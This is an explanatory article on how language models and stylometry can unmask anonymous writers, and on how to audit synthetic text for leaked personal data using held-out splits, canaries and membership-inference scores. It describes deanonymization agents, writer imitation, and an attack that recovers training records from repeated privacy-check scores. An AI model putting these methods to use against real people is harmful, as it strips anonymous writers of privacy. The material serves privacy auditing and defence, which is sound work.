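A writing sample in the same style makes an anonymous text easier for a language model to predict. With an eight-billion-parameter model, a method based on this identified the correct author for 71%, 70% and 89% of texts in three fiction collections, compared with 57%, 63% and 76% for the best style embedding. On a noisy collection of company emails, it was correct for only 21%, compared with 18% for the best embedding.

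Asking a model directly whether two texts share an author is simpler, but Miralles-González and colleagues found that this worked poorly with models of moderate size. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) combines this newer method with traditional stylometry. Its agent searches the web for candidates, calculates their stylistic features and has a language model use those values to judge the similarity.

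### One post and three candidates

Suppose somebody posts anonymously on the gardening forum, and the moderators suspect Dana, Priya or Tom. They look at three choices of style in the post and how often each suspect makes the same choice in signed posts. The figures are invented.

| Choice | Anonymous post | Dana | Priya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tho" rather than "though" | 2 times out of 2 | 80% | 50% | 10% |
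| "because" rather than "since" | 3 out of 4 | 70% | 80% | 40% |
| "??" rather than "?" | 2 out of 3 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Probability of exactly these choices | | 0.0082 | 0.0008 | 0.00005 |

The last row is the product of the probabilities. For Dana this is 0.8² × 0.7³ × 0.3 × 0.5² × 0.5, or about 0.0082. If all three were equally likely to be the author beforehand, Dana now has a 90% chance, Priya 9% and Tom less than 1%. "Because" barely separates Dana from Priya, so most of the difference between them comes from the other two habits. The calculation treats the choices as independent, which they probably aren't, since somebody typing in a hurry may well write both "tho" and "??".

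The 90% figure holds only if one of the three wrote the post. If a fourth member with similar habits had written it, the calculation would have given the same result.

To allow for that, the moderators can compare Dana with an average member. If average members write "tho" 30% of the time, "because" 60% and "??" 30%, the probability that such a member would produce the post's pattern is about 0.0005, so Dana is about 17 times more likely to produce it. But in a forum of 5,000 where everybody else had average habits, the chance that Dana wrote the post would be only 17 in 5,016, or 0.3%. Four posts with the same pattern would raise it to 94%, if one person wrote them all and the choices were independent.

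### When the author may not be on the list

If the list of candidates is sure to contain the author (a closed list), the program only has to rank them. If the author may be missing (an open list), it must also reject the best candidate when the match is too weak. Verification poses the same problem with a single candidate. Open lists and verification both need a threshold, but raw scores are a poor basis for one because some texts are harder to predict than others. Miralles-González and colleagues address this by comparing a text's score with the scores it gets from unrelated writing samples, much as the moderators compared Dana with an average member.

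Even a small error rate produces many false matches when the list of candidates is long. If a verifier wrongly accepts 1% of the people who did not write a text, an attacker who runs it on one anonymous post against 100,000 people will get about 1,000 false matches and at most one correct match. To expect no more than one false match, the attacker would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

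The AUC of 0.96 is also less impressive in this light. It means a different-author pair looks closer than a same-author pair about 4% of the time. Among 100,000 reviewers, an average of about 4,000 would look closer to a text than its real author does, although some authors would still rank at or near the top. An embedding like this can shorten the list of candidates, but it usually can't identify the author.

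Often the attacker also has many anonymous profiles whose owners are not on the list. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, give a formula for this case. Let π be the share of profiles whose owner is on the list. For those profiles, the attack names the right person at rate T and a wrong person at rate M. For all other profiles, it names somebody at rate F, always wrongly. The precision, meaning the share of named matches that are correct, is

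πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F).

With T = 50%, M = 2% and F = 1%, precision is 96% if every owner is on the list and 33% if only one in a hundred is.

Lermen and colleagues report that their attack identified at least 9% of the people who had a match, with 90% precision, even when only one profile in 10,000 had a match. By their formula, that requires a false-match rate (F) of no more than about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 profiles without a match, far too few to measure a rate that low, so the result can only mean that the attack made no false guesses among those 5,000. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%.

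### Confusing style with subject

Each person tends to write about the same subjects, so a program can appear to recognise a writer's style when it has recognised the subject. Wang and colleagues had language models write a journalist's article from a summary, without any sample of the journalist's writing. The attribution program still placed the right journalist among its five best guesses 84% to 88% of the time, when chance would give 10%. Journalists usually cover particular subjects, and the program had presumably learned which ones each journalist covered. For emails, blogs and Reddit posts, the figures were between 16% and 29%.

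There are several ways to control for subject:

- Use only features that have little to do with it, such as function words, and remove signatures and other automatic text first.
- Test on texts about subjects that do not appear in the candidate's known writing.
- During training, compare texts by different people from the same conversation, so that subject cannot tell them apart. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes an embedding trained this way on Reddit, which captured style more independently of content than earlier ones.
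- Hide the words that carry meaning, or give the program a neutral version of the text so that the meaning is already known.

It is unclear whether any of these can completely separate style from topic. Miralles-González and colleagues cite a study which found that many supposedly neutral features vary with the topic. A recipe needs more commands than a complaint, whoever writes it.

Whether a program recognises a writer by subject or by style matters to someone testing a defence, though not to an attacker, who can use either clue. If the program recognises Dana because she writes about leeks, changing her punctuation will hardly lower its score, and the tester may wrongly conclude that her style still identifies her.

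### From 100,000 blogs to disclosed facts

*The effect of author set size* reports that with many candidates and little text from each, most methods do worse than their published results suggest. In *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012) tested this harder case on 100,000 blogs. They removed three posts from a blog, reduced each post to about 1,200 features mostly unrelated to its topic, and used a classifier to identify which blog the posts came from.

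The program's top guess was right 20% of the time, and the right blog was among its top 20 guesses 35% of the time. When the program could decline to guess, more than 80% of its guesses were correct, and it still identified about 10% of the authors. Matching one blog to a different blog by the same person was harder, and the program was correct 12% of the time. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they showed that accuracy falls only slowly as the list of candidates grows.

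Lermen and colleagues' 2026 system identifies people from what they disclose and mostly ignores how they write. A language model extracts details such as job, city and interests from somebody's posts. The system converts these details into an embedding and finds the closest candidates. A stronger model then reasons about which candidate fits, and the system names somebody only if that model is confident enough.

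In one experiment, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links. At 99% precision, their system found 45.1% of them. An older method, which matched attributes such as employers and programming languages, found 0.1%. The people in this test had once linked their two accounts publicly, so they were probably less careful than somebody who wants to stay anonymous, as the researchers acknowledge.

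In another experiment, they split each Reddit user's film discussions into two profiles and searched for matches using only film titles, estimated ratings and dates. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users whose profiles shared one film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. The final check used the full text of the profiles, so wording may also have helped, but the number of shared films clearly had a large effect on the match rate.

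Conversations with a chatbot can reveal a person's identity in the same way. Anthropic had published partly redacted transcripts of an AI interviewing 125 scientists about their work. Lermen and colleagues ran a web-searching agent on the 33 who discussed their past research. They checked the matches by hand and judged that the agent had correctly identified nine scientists, though they could not be certain.

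The large gains of early 2026 therefore came from cheap and thorough reading of facts, and they are little evidence about style. This kind of search could identify Dana from her leeks, her small child and the plots near Mill Road, even if an editor had corrected all her punctuation.

### Models that already know the writer

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished column, with no list of candidate authors and no web search, and the model named her as the author. Her article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that it also named her from a school progress report, a fantasy novel and an essay she had written 15 years earlier. A friend ran the test on his own computer to rule out hints from her account and got the same answer.

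Other writers soon tried it. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who found that the model needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify her, but only 124 words of a eulogy. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports a successful test with part of a 2019 book, which is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the training data. A minor blogger describes the same result in *claude knows who you are*.

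In Piper's tests, the model could not identify friends of hers who had published little under their own names. Instead it named other members of the same circle, including Piper, presumably because friends pick up each other's writing habits. The model's explanations were often nonsense, so a plausible explanation is not evidence that the name is right.

In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) systematically tested in November whether models could name the author of a single text from what they had learned in training. The largest collection held 15,136 unpublished peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Claude Fable 5.2, the best of the five models, named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 31% of 1,258 Reddit comments posted after its training data ended.

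This is not memorisation in the sense of retaining a particular passage, since the models could not have seen these texts. What they had probably seen was other writing by, or about, the same people. Accuracy for Fable 5.2 rose steeply with a writer's public presence:

| Writer | Texts with the right author named |
|---|---|
| Reddit user with no posts in that community in the past year | 2% |
| Reddit user with 1–50 posts there | 13% |
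| Reddit user with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction author with no profile on Goodreads, a book-review site | 4% |
| Fiction author with 1,000–10,000 Goodreads ratings | 50% |
| Fiction author with more than 10,000 ratings | 100% |

The best predictor Desai and colleagues found of whether a model could identify an account was the model's rating of how familiar it was with the name. For Claude Opus 5.5, this rating separated the Reddit accounts the model could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the amount each account had posted. However, familiarity is only indirect evidence about the training data. Determining whether a given person's writing was in that data is a separate problem, called user inference.

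Fable 5.2's confidence scores are a fairly good guide to which of its answers are right. On the public texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker can therefore discard the low-confidence answers, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of the risk to a writer whose style the model has learned well.

Style is only part of how models identify writers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work in public reviews and 17% of those who didn't. Opus 5.5 named an author for 12% of 34 recent research papers from five keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. The full text contains more facts as well as more evidence of style, so the rise from 53% to 76% can't be attributed to style alone.

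Rewriting a text in a different style gives a better idea of how much style contributes to identifying its writer. Desai and colleagues had another model disguise the style of 398 private reviews while keeping their meaning. The two models they tested then identified the writers with about 15% accuracy, down from 41%, which suggests that wording mattered a lot. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the subject reveals who wrote them.

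The lower rows, for Reddit users and unknown authors, are the most relevant to somebody like Dana, who has a few dozen posts on a small gardening forum. Even those figures may be too high for her, because AI companies have probably trained on far more of Reddit than of her forum. The risk would change if somebody trained a model on the forum's archive with usernames attached.

### Imitating an ordinary writer

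A model that can recognise a writer's style may also be able to imitate it. Wang and colleagues gave six models five samples by each of about 400 ordinary writers, plus a summary of what to write, and had a verifier compare the imitations with the real texts. The verifier accepted as the writer's own about 95% to 97% of the imitated news articles and emails, 50% to 66% of the Reddit posts, and 17% to 21% of the blogs.

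The high pass rates are misleading because much of the apparent imitation came from matching content. Even without writing samples, the tested models passed for 93% to 94% of news articles and about 85% of emails. Samples helped with blogs, where the pass rate without them was 8% to 10%, but most blog attempts still failed.

Gupta and Ishihara removed the shared content by having models write Amazon reviews about a new kind of product. They gave six models three reviews at a time by each of 100 people and counted an imitation as successful if its embedding was within the same-author distance. Five of the models succeeded 0% to 2.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, but it copied about 700 sentences from the samples under each type of prompt, compared with 58 identical sentences between two sets of reviews by the same people. The success rates may overstate the models'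 ability, because Gupta and Ishihara chose unusually consistent writers, and consistency made a person easier to imitate.

Models can be better at identifying writers they learned about in training. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a Reddit username and the name of a community, had it write two comments in that person's style, and then had the same model guess whom the comments imitated. It named the target from at least one imitation for 45% of the accounts that it rated as familiar and had also identified from real comments, and for none of the accounts that met neither condition. Since the same model wrote and judged the comments, it may have been recognising its own idea of the person, and the imitations might not have convinced a human reader.

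All three experiments used general models that had not been fine-tuned on the writers they were to imitate. Gupta and Ishihara cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on one person's writing produced convincing personalised text. Training a generator on users' posts is closer to that kind of fine-tuning, although the organisation mixes many people's writing and usually does not want to imitate any of them.

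## Searching synthetic text for copied passages and personal details

The simplest release test is to scan the synthetic text with a program that detects names, phone numbers and other personal details, and count the results. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports at least one such detail in 0.5% to 1.2% of the synthetic samples. As the paper acknowledges, this rate is only a rough proxy for leakage, because it doesn't distinguish details the model copied from ones it invented.

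Comparing the output with the original records is better, but a match may still be a phantom disclosure, one that would have occurred without that person's data. To account for this, Amin and colleagues also search the output for details from records that the generator never received.

### How the test works

Suppose the gardening forum wants to test its generator before it publishes a synthetic archive. It would proceed as follows:

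1. Toss a coin for each member to put them in the training half or the held-out half, and keep all of a member's posts together.
2. Give the generator only the training half and have it write the synthetic posts.
3. List the features, such as phone numbers, that are rare in the whole collection. The strictest list contains only features that occur once.
4. Search the synthetic posts for every feature on the list.
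5. Count how many of the features found came from each half.

Every match with the held-out half is a phantom, meaning a coincidental match, because the generator was not trained on that half. Members were assigned to the two halves at random, so phantoms should be about equally common in the training half. If the training half has many more matches, the generator has probably reproduced some of the training records.

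The features have to be rare because common ones can't be traced to individual records. Thousands of members mention greenhouses, so the word will turn up in the output whichever posts the generator was trained on.

The test needs only one round of training and generation and no access to the model's weights, so it also works when the forum uses a commercial model through an API. But the forum must keep the held-out posts away from the generator entirely, including as examples in prompts. It must also choose them at random. If it held out the newest posts, the two halves would differ in their subjects, which could explain a difference in matches.

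### What to search for

Amin and colleagues search for three types of feature. Personal identifiers are the easiest to interpret, because anyone can see why a leaked bank account number matters. A Google service for detecting sensitive data finds these identifiers in both the original and the synthetic text.

The next type is a string of 11 to 20 consecutive words. The 12 words "Got spare netting if anyone near the Mill Road plots wants it", from Dana's post, contain two strings of 11 words and one of 12. A string this long rarely recurs by chance, unless it is a quotation or boilerplate. However, if a model copies a passage but changes one word in every eleven, the search finds no match.

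Embeddings can detect reworded content. The tester computes an embedding for each original and synthetic record, then uses cosine similarity to find the synthetic record closest in meaning to each original. A record counts as rare if few others resemble it, and Amin and colleagues used the rarest 5% in their main comparison. Because the score gives a degree of similarity rather than a definite match, the tester checks whether training records tend to have closer synthetic neighbours than held-out records do.

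### Why phantoms occur

Some phantoms are coincidental matches. Suppose a town has 10,000 possible phone numbers, and 300 forum members have each posted a different one. A generator that makes up 200 different local numbers at random will match about six of the members' numbers, three from each half of the group. Ten times as much text will probably produce many more matches, so a raw count depends on how much text is generated as well as on what leaked.

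Other details are predictable. If a company's email addresses all consist of a first name, a dot and a surname, a model that invents an employee called John Smith will also produce the real John Smith's address. A model may also have learned a passage during pretraining. Perhaps only one forum member quoted a proverb about planting potatoes, but the model could have learned it from many other websites.

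A phantom can still do harm, because someone whose real phone number appears in a published archive will get the same unwanted calls whether the generator copied the number or guessed it. Amin and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the number of phantoms as well as the excess.

### The calculation

The tester starts from the assumption that the generator's output does not depend on which records it received, which Amin and colleagues call zero learning. Let ℓ be the number of listed features that appear in the output, and let each of them occur in exactly k of the original records. For record i, let d<sub>i</sub> be how many of these features it contains, and let s<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the record is in the training half and 0 if not. The test statistic is the number of matches with training records:

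T = Σ d<sub>i</sub> s<sub>i</sub>.

If the model learned nothing and each record had a probability p of going into the training half, T should be about ℓkp. With equal halves and features that occur once, this is half of all the matches.

T will vary by chance, so the tester rejects zero learning only if T reaches a critical value:

c = ℓkp + √( ½ · ln(1/α) · Σ d<sub>i</sub>² ).

Here α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, usually 5%. The sum of squares allows for several matches coming from one record. These matches all fall in the same half, so ten of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to the ten separate pieces that matches from ten records would provide.

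Subtracting the same allowance from T gives a cautious estimate of the share of matches that come from the training half:

p̂ = ( T − √( ½ · ln(1/α) · Σ d<sub>i</sub>² ) ) / ℓk.

With equal halves, a value of p̂ above 0.5 is evidence of a leak. It also gives a minimum for ε, the parameter of differential privacy. Before anyone looks at the output, the odds that a given record is in the training half are 1 to 1. Under the guarantee, adding the record can make any output at most e<sup>ε</sup> times more probable, so after the output appears, the odds can be at most e<sup>ε</sup> to 1. The expected share of matches from the training half is therefore at most e<sup>ε</sup>/(1 + e<sup>ε</sup>), which means that

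ε ≥ ln( p̂ / (1 − p̂) ).

According to a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, differential privacy sets an upper bound on the risk, whereas an audit gives a lower bound. A low audit result therefore does not guarantee privacy.

### Results for fine-tuned generators

Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on half of Finance, a collection of 55,940 fictitious financial documents such as loan applications. In the synthetic documents, they found 763 identifiers that occurred only once in the originals. Of these, 492 were in the training half and 271 were in the held-out half.

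If about 271 of the training matches were also phantoms, the remaining 221 were probably true disclosures. Counting all 492 as leaks would have more than doubled the true figure. But the test does not show which 221 were real, so a cautious organisation would have to remove all 492.

Zero learning predicts 381.5 training matches. If all 763 matches had come from different documents, the critical value would be about 415. The reported bound implies that some documents supplied several matches and that the critical value was about 423. The actual count of 492 is well above this, and by the same formula the probability of so many training matches under zero learning is only about one in a billion. Subtracting the allowance of about 42 gives

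p̂ = (492 − 42) / 763 ≈ 0.590,

ε ≥ ln(0.590 / 0.410) ≈ 0.36.

The ε of 0.36 is only a minimum, so it is not the strong guarantee that a maximum of 0.36 would be. Another of Amin and colleagues' tests, which uses word strings to guess which records were in the training half, gives a minimum of 3.24 for the same synthetic documents.

They also tested Panorama, which contains 384,789 posts, reviews and similar texts by fictitious people, and Panorama+, which contains those people's profiles. For each collection, they trained one generator in the ordinary way and another with DP-SGD, a training method that satisfies differential privacy. The table shows the identifier matches.

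| Collection | Ordinary fine-tuning: training / held-out | p̂ | Private training: training / held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 492 / 271 | 0.590 | 15 / 11 |
| Panorama | 39 / 16 | 0.544 | 1 / 2 |
| Panorama+ | 356 / 230 | 0.556 | 0 / 0 |

All three ordinary generators leaked identifiers. The privately trained generators produced few identifier matches, and these were consistent with phantoms. But this is a weak test of the privately trained Finance generator, because at least 21 of its 26 matches would have had to come from the training half to reach the critical value. That generator's 13,693 string matches did not show a leak either, with 53% coming from the training half and a p̂ of 0.458.

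Two of the string results for ordinary fine-tuning contain an error. The training half supplied 11,942 of the 20,491 matching strings in Finance, a share of 0.58, and 3,211 of 5,114 in Panorama, a share of 0.63. The paper gives p̂ as 0.827 and 0.654, but p̂ is the share minus an allowance for chance, so it can't be higher than the share. The latest version, dated 5 November 2026, still contains both figures, along with the minimum values for ε that follow from them, 1.56 and 0.64. Even with no allowance for chance, the counts would give minimum values for ε of only 0.33 and 0.52.

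The correct bounds depend on how the matches were distributed among the records. The paper does not report this, so it is unclear whether these two string results show a leak, although the identifier results for the same generators do. In Panorama+, slightly more matching strings came from the held-out half (342) than from the training half (322).

### Results for rewritten records

Amin and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash reword every training record in six collections, with instructions not to reproduce exact sentences or include personal information. The six were the three collections above, New York Times reader comments, tweets, and LinkedIn job adverts (which they call Postings).

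Each original record received a score based on its matches or closest neighbour in the synthetic text. The AUC for telling training records from held-out ones then measured how well the output reveals which records were used for training.

| Collection | Identifier matches: training / held-out | AUC with strings | AUC with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times comments | – | 0.73 | 0.93 |
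| Tweets | – | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Postings | 116 / 5 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Panorama+ | 1 / 1 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Finance | 17 / 14 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Panorama | 37 / 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

The instructions did not always work. In Postings, 116 of the 121 matching identifiers came from the training half, which gives a p̂ of 0.836. In Finance, the model also copied strings of words. Its output had 26,602 matches in the training half and 1,676 in the held-out half.

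Comparing embeddings revealed much more than comparing strings for the comments and tweets. One comment was about whether FIFA would cancel titles won by Colombian football clubs with drug-cartel owners. The synthetic version named the same three clubs and made much the same argument in different words, so a search for copied strings would probably have missed it.

An AUC of 0.93 is less surprising given that every training comment has its own paraphrase in the output and no held-out comment does. The result shows that the paraphrases stayed close enough to the original comments to be linked to them. It applies only to unusual comments, because the method gives no embedding score to records that resemble many others.

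Amin and colleagues also convert these scores into a minimum for ε. They guess that every record above a certain similarity was in the training half, then compare the number of correct guesses with the largest number that a given ε would plausibly allow. This minimum was 5.28 for the comments and 5.01 for the tweets. An ε of 5.28 allows an expected share of correct guesses as high as 99.5%, so almost all the guesses must have been correct.

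For comparison, they ran a canary-based method that Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) designed for synthetic text in *The Canary's Echo*. Its AUC was between 0.51 and 0.53 on the six collections. However, the two sets of figures measure different things, because the canary method tests how well an attacker can detect planted records rather than real ones.

A close embedding does not always mean that private facts have leaked, so somebody has to read the closest pairs to find out what they have in common. Amin and colleagues give an example from Panorama in which the original text describes Richard Hunt, a childcare worker born on 19 July 1954 to Lance and Gabrielle Hunt. The closest synthetic text also describes a childcare worker called Richard Hunt, but he was born on 11 October 1946 to Jeremy and Laura Hunt.

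The string results for the New York Times comments show why the number of records matters. Of 1,368 matching strings, 1,358 came from the training half, yet p̂ was only 0.308, so the test did not find a leak. This is because strings overlap. A copied passage of 60 words contains 455 different strings of 11 to 20 words, so three such passages would produce almost all of the matches. All three would come from the training half by chance one time in eight. The low p̂ implies that the matches were concentrated in a few comments, with about as much statistical weight as three separate ones. But if the generator did copy three long passages, it exposed their writers' text even though the result was not statistically significant.

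The result also depends on how rare a record must be to be included in the test. When Amin and colleagues included more ordinary records, the test became weaker for rewritten text in most collections. For fine-tuned generators, it sometimes became stronger, presumably because a fine-tuned model learns common patterns before rare ones. A tester may therefore want to try several rarity thresholds, but each extra test raises the chance of a false alarm. Three tests at the 5% level can have a combined false-alarm rate of up to 15%.

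### How the test can mislead

The test can only find what is on its list of features. The list of identifiers had only 35 entries for the New York Times comments and 68 for the tweets, and Amin and colleagues' identifier test gave a minimum ε of 0 for both. A forum that had searched only for identifiers might have released both collections as safe, although embeddings revealed which records had gone into them. Even all three types of feature together could miss a phone number spelled out in words, and none is designed to detect a person's writing style.

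Splitting a collection by record instead of by person can hide a leak. Amin and colleagues split Panorama by record, and because it has about 40 records per person, almost everybody had records in both halves. Suppose Dana posted her phone number in nine posts, with about half of them in each half of the collection. A list of features that occur once would omit the number, even though repetition makes the model more likely to memorise it. If the tester also included features that occur nine times, the number would count as four or five training matches and four or five held-out matches, even if the generator had copied it directly from her posts. The test would find hardly any excess of training matches.

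Related posts cause a similar problem. If a post by Dana in the training half has nearly the same meaning as one in the held-out half, a copy of the first will also resemble the second, and the tester would count part of a real leak as a phantom. Keeping each person's records in the same half avoids both problems, provided the tester also counts the people who share a feature rather than the records. If the forum knows that several accounts belong to one person, it should put them in the same half. It should also deal with other members' quotations of that person's posts.

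The test is harder to interpret if the base model was pretrained on the collection. The comments, tweets and job adverts came from public datasets, so Gemini may have learned some of them in pretraining, including records in the held-out half. If it reproduces one of those held-out records, the test counts a phantom. This is correct if the forum wants to measure what its own use of the archive added. But the excess is the wrong measure if the forum wants to know whether the synthetic archive contains real members' words, because a model that had already learned the whole archive could reproduce both halves equally often, leaving no excess. For that purpose, the forum should treat the held-out matches as possible exposures too.

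The test can also miss small leaks. With equal halves, a 5% false-alarm rate and one match per record, the formula needs at least six matches to reject zero learning, even if all of them come from the training half, so five leaked home addresses would not be enough. The test is useful for judging whether the generator tends to copy in general, but it can't replace reading the matches.

A clean result also applies only to the text that the forum tested, and memorised text may not have appeared in that sample. Amin and colleagues could separate members from non-members with an AUC of 0.62 using the loss of the model they had fine-tuned on Panorama, compared with 0.53 using word strings in the synthetic text. Publishing the model, or generating much more text from it, could therefore expose more. If the forum retrains the generator on the whole archive after the test, the result does not cover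 the new version, and no held-out half remains for testing it.

### Pass marks based on similarity

A simpler check measures whether the synthetic records are suspiciously close to the originals. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023) reviewed 12 companies that sell synthetic data and found that most used some version of this check. Five relied on it without offering differential privacy.

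In the most common version, the tester measures the distance from each synthetic record to the closest training record and finds the 5th percentile, the distance that only 5% of synthetic records fall below. The tester then does the same for the held-out records. The collection passes if

Q<sub>5%</sub>(synthetic to training) ≥ Q<sub>5%</sub>(held-out to training),

where Q<sub>5%</sub> is the 5th percentile. Companies often add two further checks. One counts identical records, and the other divides the distance to the closest training record by the distance to the second closest.

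Amin and colleagues propose a test that compares the same synthetic text with two random halves of the real collection. The halves should differ only by chance unless the generator has learned from one of them. The pass mark also uses held-out records, but it compares the synthetic records with them. A generator can therefore pass by producing mostly unrealistic text that is far from every real record, even if it also copies a few people's records.

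The 5th percentile also doesn't reflect the closest records, which matter most. A release of 100,000 synthetic posts could contain 4,900 near-copies and still pass if the rest were far enough from the originals. The check for identical records would miss them if each differed from its original by one comma.

Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed several such failures. In one, the synthetic data passed all three checks even though it contained every unusual training record with only a tiny change. The rest of the data was copies of a single bland record, five times as many as there were training records. A synthetic dataset that exactly copied the held-out half also passed, although releasing it would publish half of the private records.

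The checks can also reject harmless data. Ganev and De Cristofaro drew 1,000 datasets from the same distribution as the private data, without using any private records. Only 274 passed, and which ones did depended largely on chance.

In their most dramatic result, an attack recovered 78% to 100% of the unusual training records. The attacker needed repeated access to the generator and the scores from the checks, and used the scores to correct a guessed record one value at a time. With only one set of scores, the attack recovered 8% to 17% of the unusual records in one small dataset, where most of its guesses were wrong, and none in the others. The attack is therefore a serious threat to a company that lets customers run the checks as often as they like, but a much smaller one to a forum that publishes a single collection and keeps its scores private.

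The same precaution applies to the rare-feature test. If outsiders could submit their own text, they could add one phone number and see whether the count of matches changed.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic datasets that pass distance-based privacy checks are private. They generated more than 10,000 datasets, most of which passed, and ran membership inference attacks on the training records. In one experiment, all the datasets passed, but the attack had an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 of the 1,000 training records and at least 0.6 for 200. The distance scores also did not reliably distinguish risky datasets from safe ones.

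In one of their cases, only one person in a set of US census records had "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. Generators trained with that person's record produced the value in 92% of the synthetic datasets, and generators trained without it never did. The synthetic records containing the value were otherwise quite different from the original, so the distance checks did not detect the leak. A list of values that occur only once in the training data would have included it.

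An earlier proposal, *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021), is more like Amin and colleagues' approach. It calculates the share of synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to any record in a held-out set of the same size, which should be about 50% if the generator has not copied. But this share is an average over the whole output. If 100 of 100,000 synthetic posts were copies and the rest were evenly divided, the share would rise only to 50.05%, whereas the copies would stand out in a count of rare features.

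The 2021 proposal also warns against deleting synthetic records that are identical to real ones, because in a large enough output, a record's absence would reveal that it was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated this with points on a plane, where the deletions left visible holes around unusual records. The risk is probably smaller for free text, because any synthetic archive lacks almost every possible post.

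All of this evidence comes from tables of data or simple images, not prose. But similarity metrics are likely to have the same weakness when applied to posts, because changing the digits of a phone number barely alters a post's meaning. The distance between embeddings is therefore a poor guide to whether the number is real. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data*, the result of an expert consensus process, recommends avoiding similarity metrics because they have no precise interpretation. It advises organisations instead to measure whether an attacker could infer that somebody's record was in the data, or learn something new about them.

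## Testing whether a record or a person was in the training data

A membership inference attack can do harm just by showing that someone's record was in the training data. For example, if a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, the attack reveals that the person had that disease. The attack is also a general test for leaks, because if nobody can tell whether Dana's post was in the training data, the synthetic archive cannot reveal much that came only from her post.

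To measure how well such an attack works, a tester needs some records that were in the training data and some that were not. The search for rare features gets them by holding back half of the real posts. The tester can instead plant canaries, which are artificial records written for the test. The forum can then train on all its real posts, and can read, repeat and publish the canaries without exposing anyone.

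### How a canary audit works

The forum would proceed as follows:

1. Write a few thousand artificial posts in the same format as the real ones.
2. Toss a coin for each canary. If it lands heads, add the canary to the training data, once or several times. If it lands tails, keep the canary out as a control.
3. Train the generator and have it write the synthetic posts.
4. Give every canary a score for how strongly the model, or the synthetic text, suggests that it was in the training data.
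5. Measure how well the scores separate the included canaries from the excluded ones.

As in the search for rare features, a clear difference between the two groups is evidence of a leak. With 500 canaries in each group, an attack that does no better than guessing usually has an AUC between 0.46 and 0.54. Because each canary has its own coin toss, a single training run provides thousands of trials.

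The same idea can work when private posts appear only in the generator's prompt. *ContextLeak* (2025) outlines an audit of one such method. The tester adds a canary to the private posts and checks whether it changes the probability of a rare word during generation. To do this, the tester needs the model's probabilities, which the released text does not contain.

### Exposure, an early measure

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) used canaries to test earlier neural networks. In an example from their slides, they added the sentence "Nicholas's Social Security Number is 281-26-5017" to a standard text collection and trained a network on it. When they gave the network the words before the number, it continued with "disappointed in an". From that output alone, the network would seem to have learned nothing about the number.

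Their measure, exposure, checks whether the network still finds the planted number more probable than the alternatives. The tester ranks every possible number by its probability and calculates

exposure = log<sub>2</sub> |R| − log<sub>2</sub> rank,

where |R| is the number of possibilities and the most probable one has rank 1. There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so exposure runs from 0 to about 30. If the network has learned nothing, the planted number is equally likely to have any rank, and its exposure will be below 1 half the time. An exposure of 20 would put it among the likeliest thousand or so.

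Exposure compares a canary with similar strings that were not inserted into the training data, much as later audits compare included and excluded canaries. But exposure depends on the model's probabilities, which someone with only a published archive cannot calculate.

### Attacking the model and attacking its text

An attacker with access to the fine-tuned model usually compares it with the original model:

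s(c) = log P(c | fine-tuned model) − log P(c | original model).

Subtracting the second term matters because some canaries are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic text, attacks that use the raw loss often fail on large language models.

Meeus and colleagues designed attacks that use only the synthetic text. One measures how similar a canary is to the closest synthetic texts and takes the average. The other, which worked better, fits a two-word n-gram model to the synthetic text. This is a very simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it by counting pairs. For a canary with the words w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>L</sub>, the score is

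s(c) = Σ log [ ( #(w<sub>i−1</sub> w<sub>i</sub>) + 1 ) / ( #(w<sub>i−1</sub>) + V ) ],

where the sum runs from the second word to the last, # is the number of occurrences in the synthetic text, and V is the number of different words in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to each count is called smoothing. Without it, a single pair missing from the synthetic text would give the whole canary a probability of zero.

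Suppose the forum's canary is "leeks hate jazz". The vocabulary has 900 words, and "leeks" and "hate" each occur 100 times in the synthetic archive. If neither of the canary's word pairs occurs there, each gets a probability of 1/1,000, and the score is 2 × ln 0.001, or −13.8. Suppose instead that the generator was trained on the canary, and its archive contains "leeks hate" three times and "hate jazz" once. The probabilities rise to 4/1,000 and 2/1,000, and the score rises to −11.7. The score can rise even if the archive doesn't contain the whole canary, since the pairs could come from sentences such as "leeks hate drought" and "my neighbours hate jazz".

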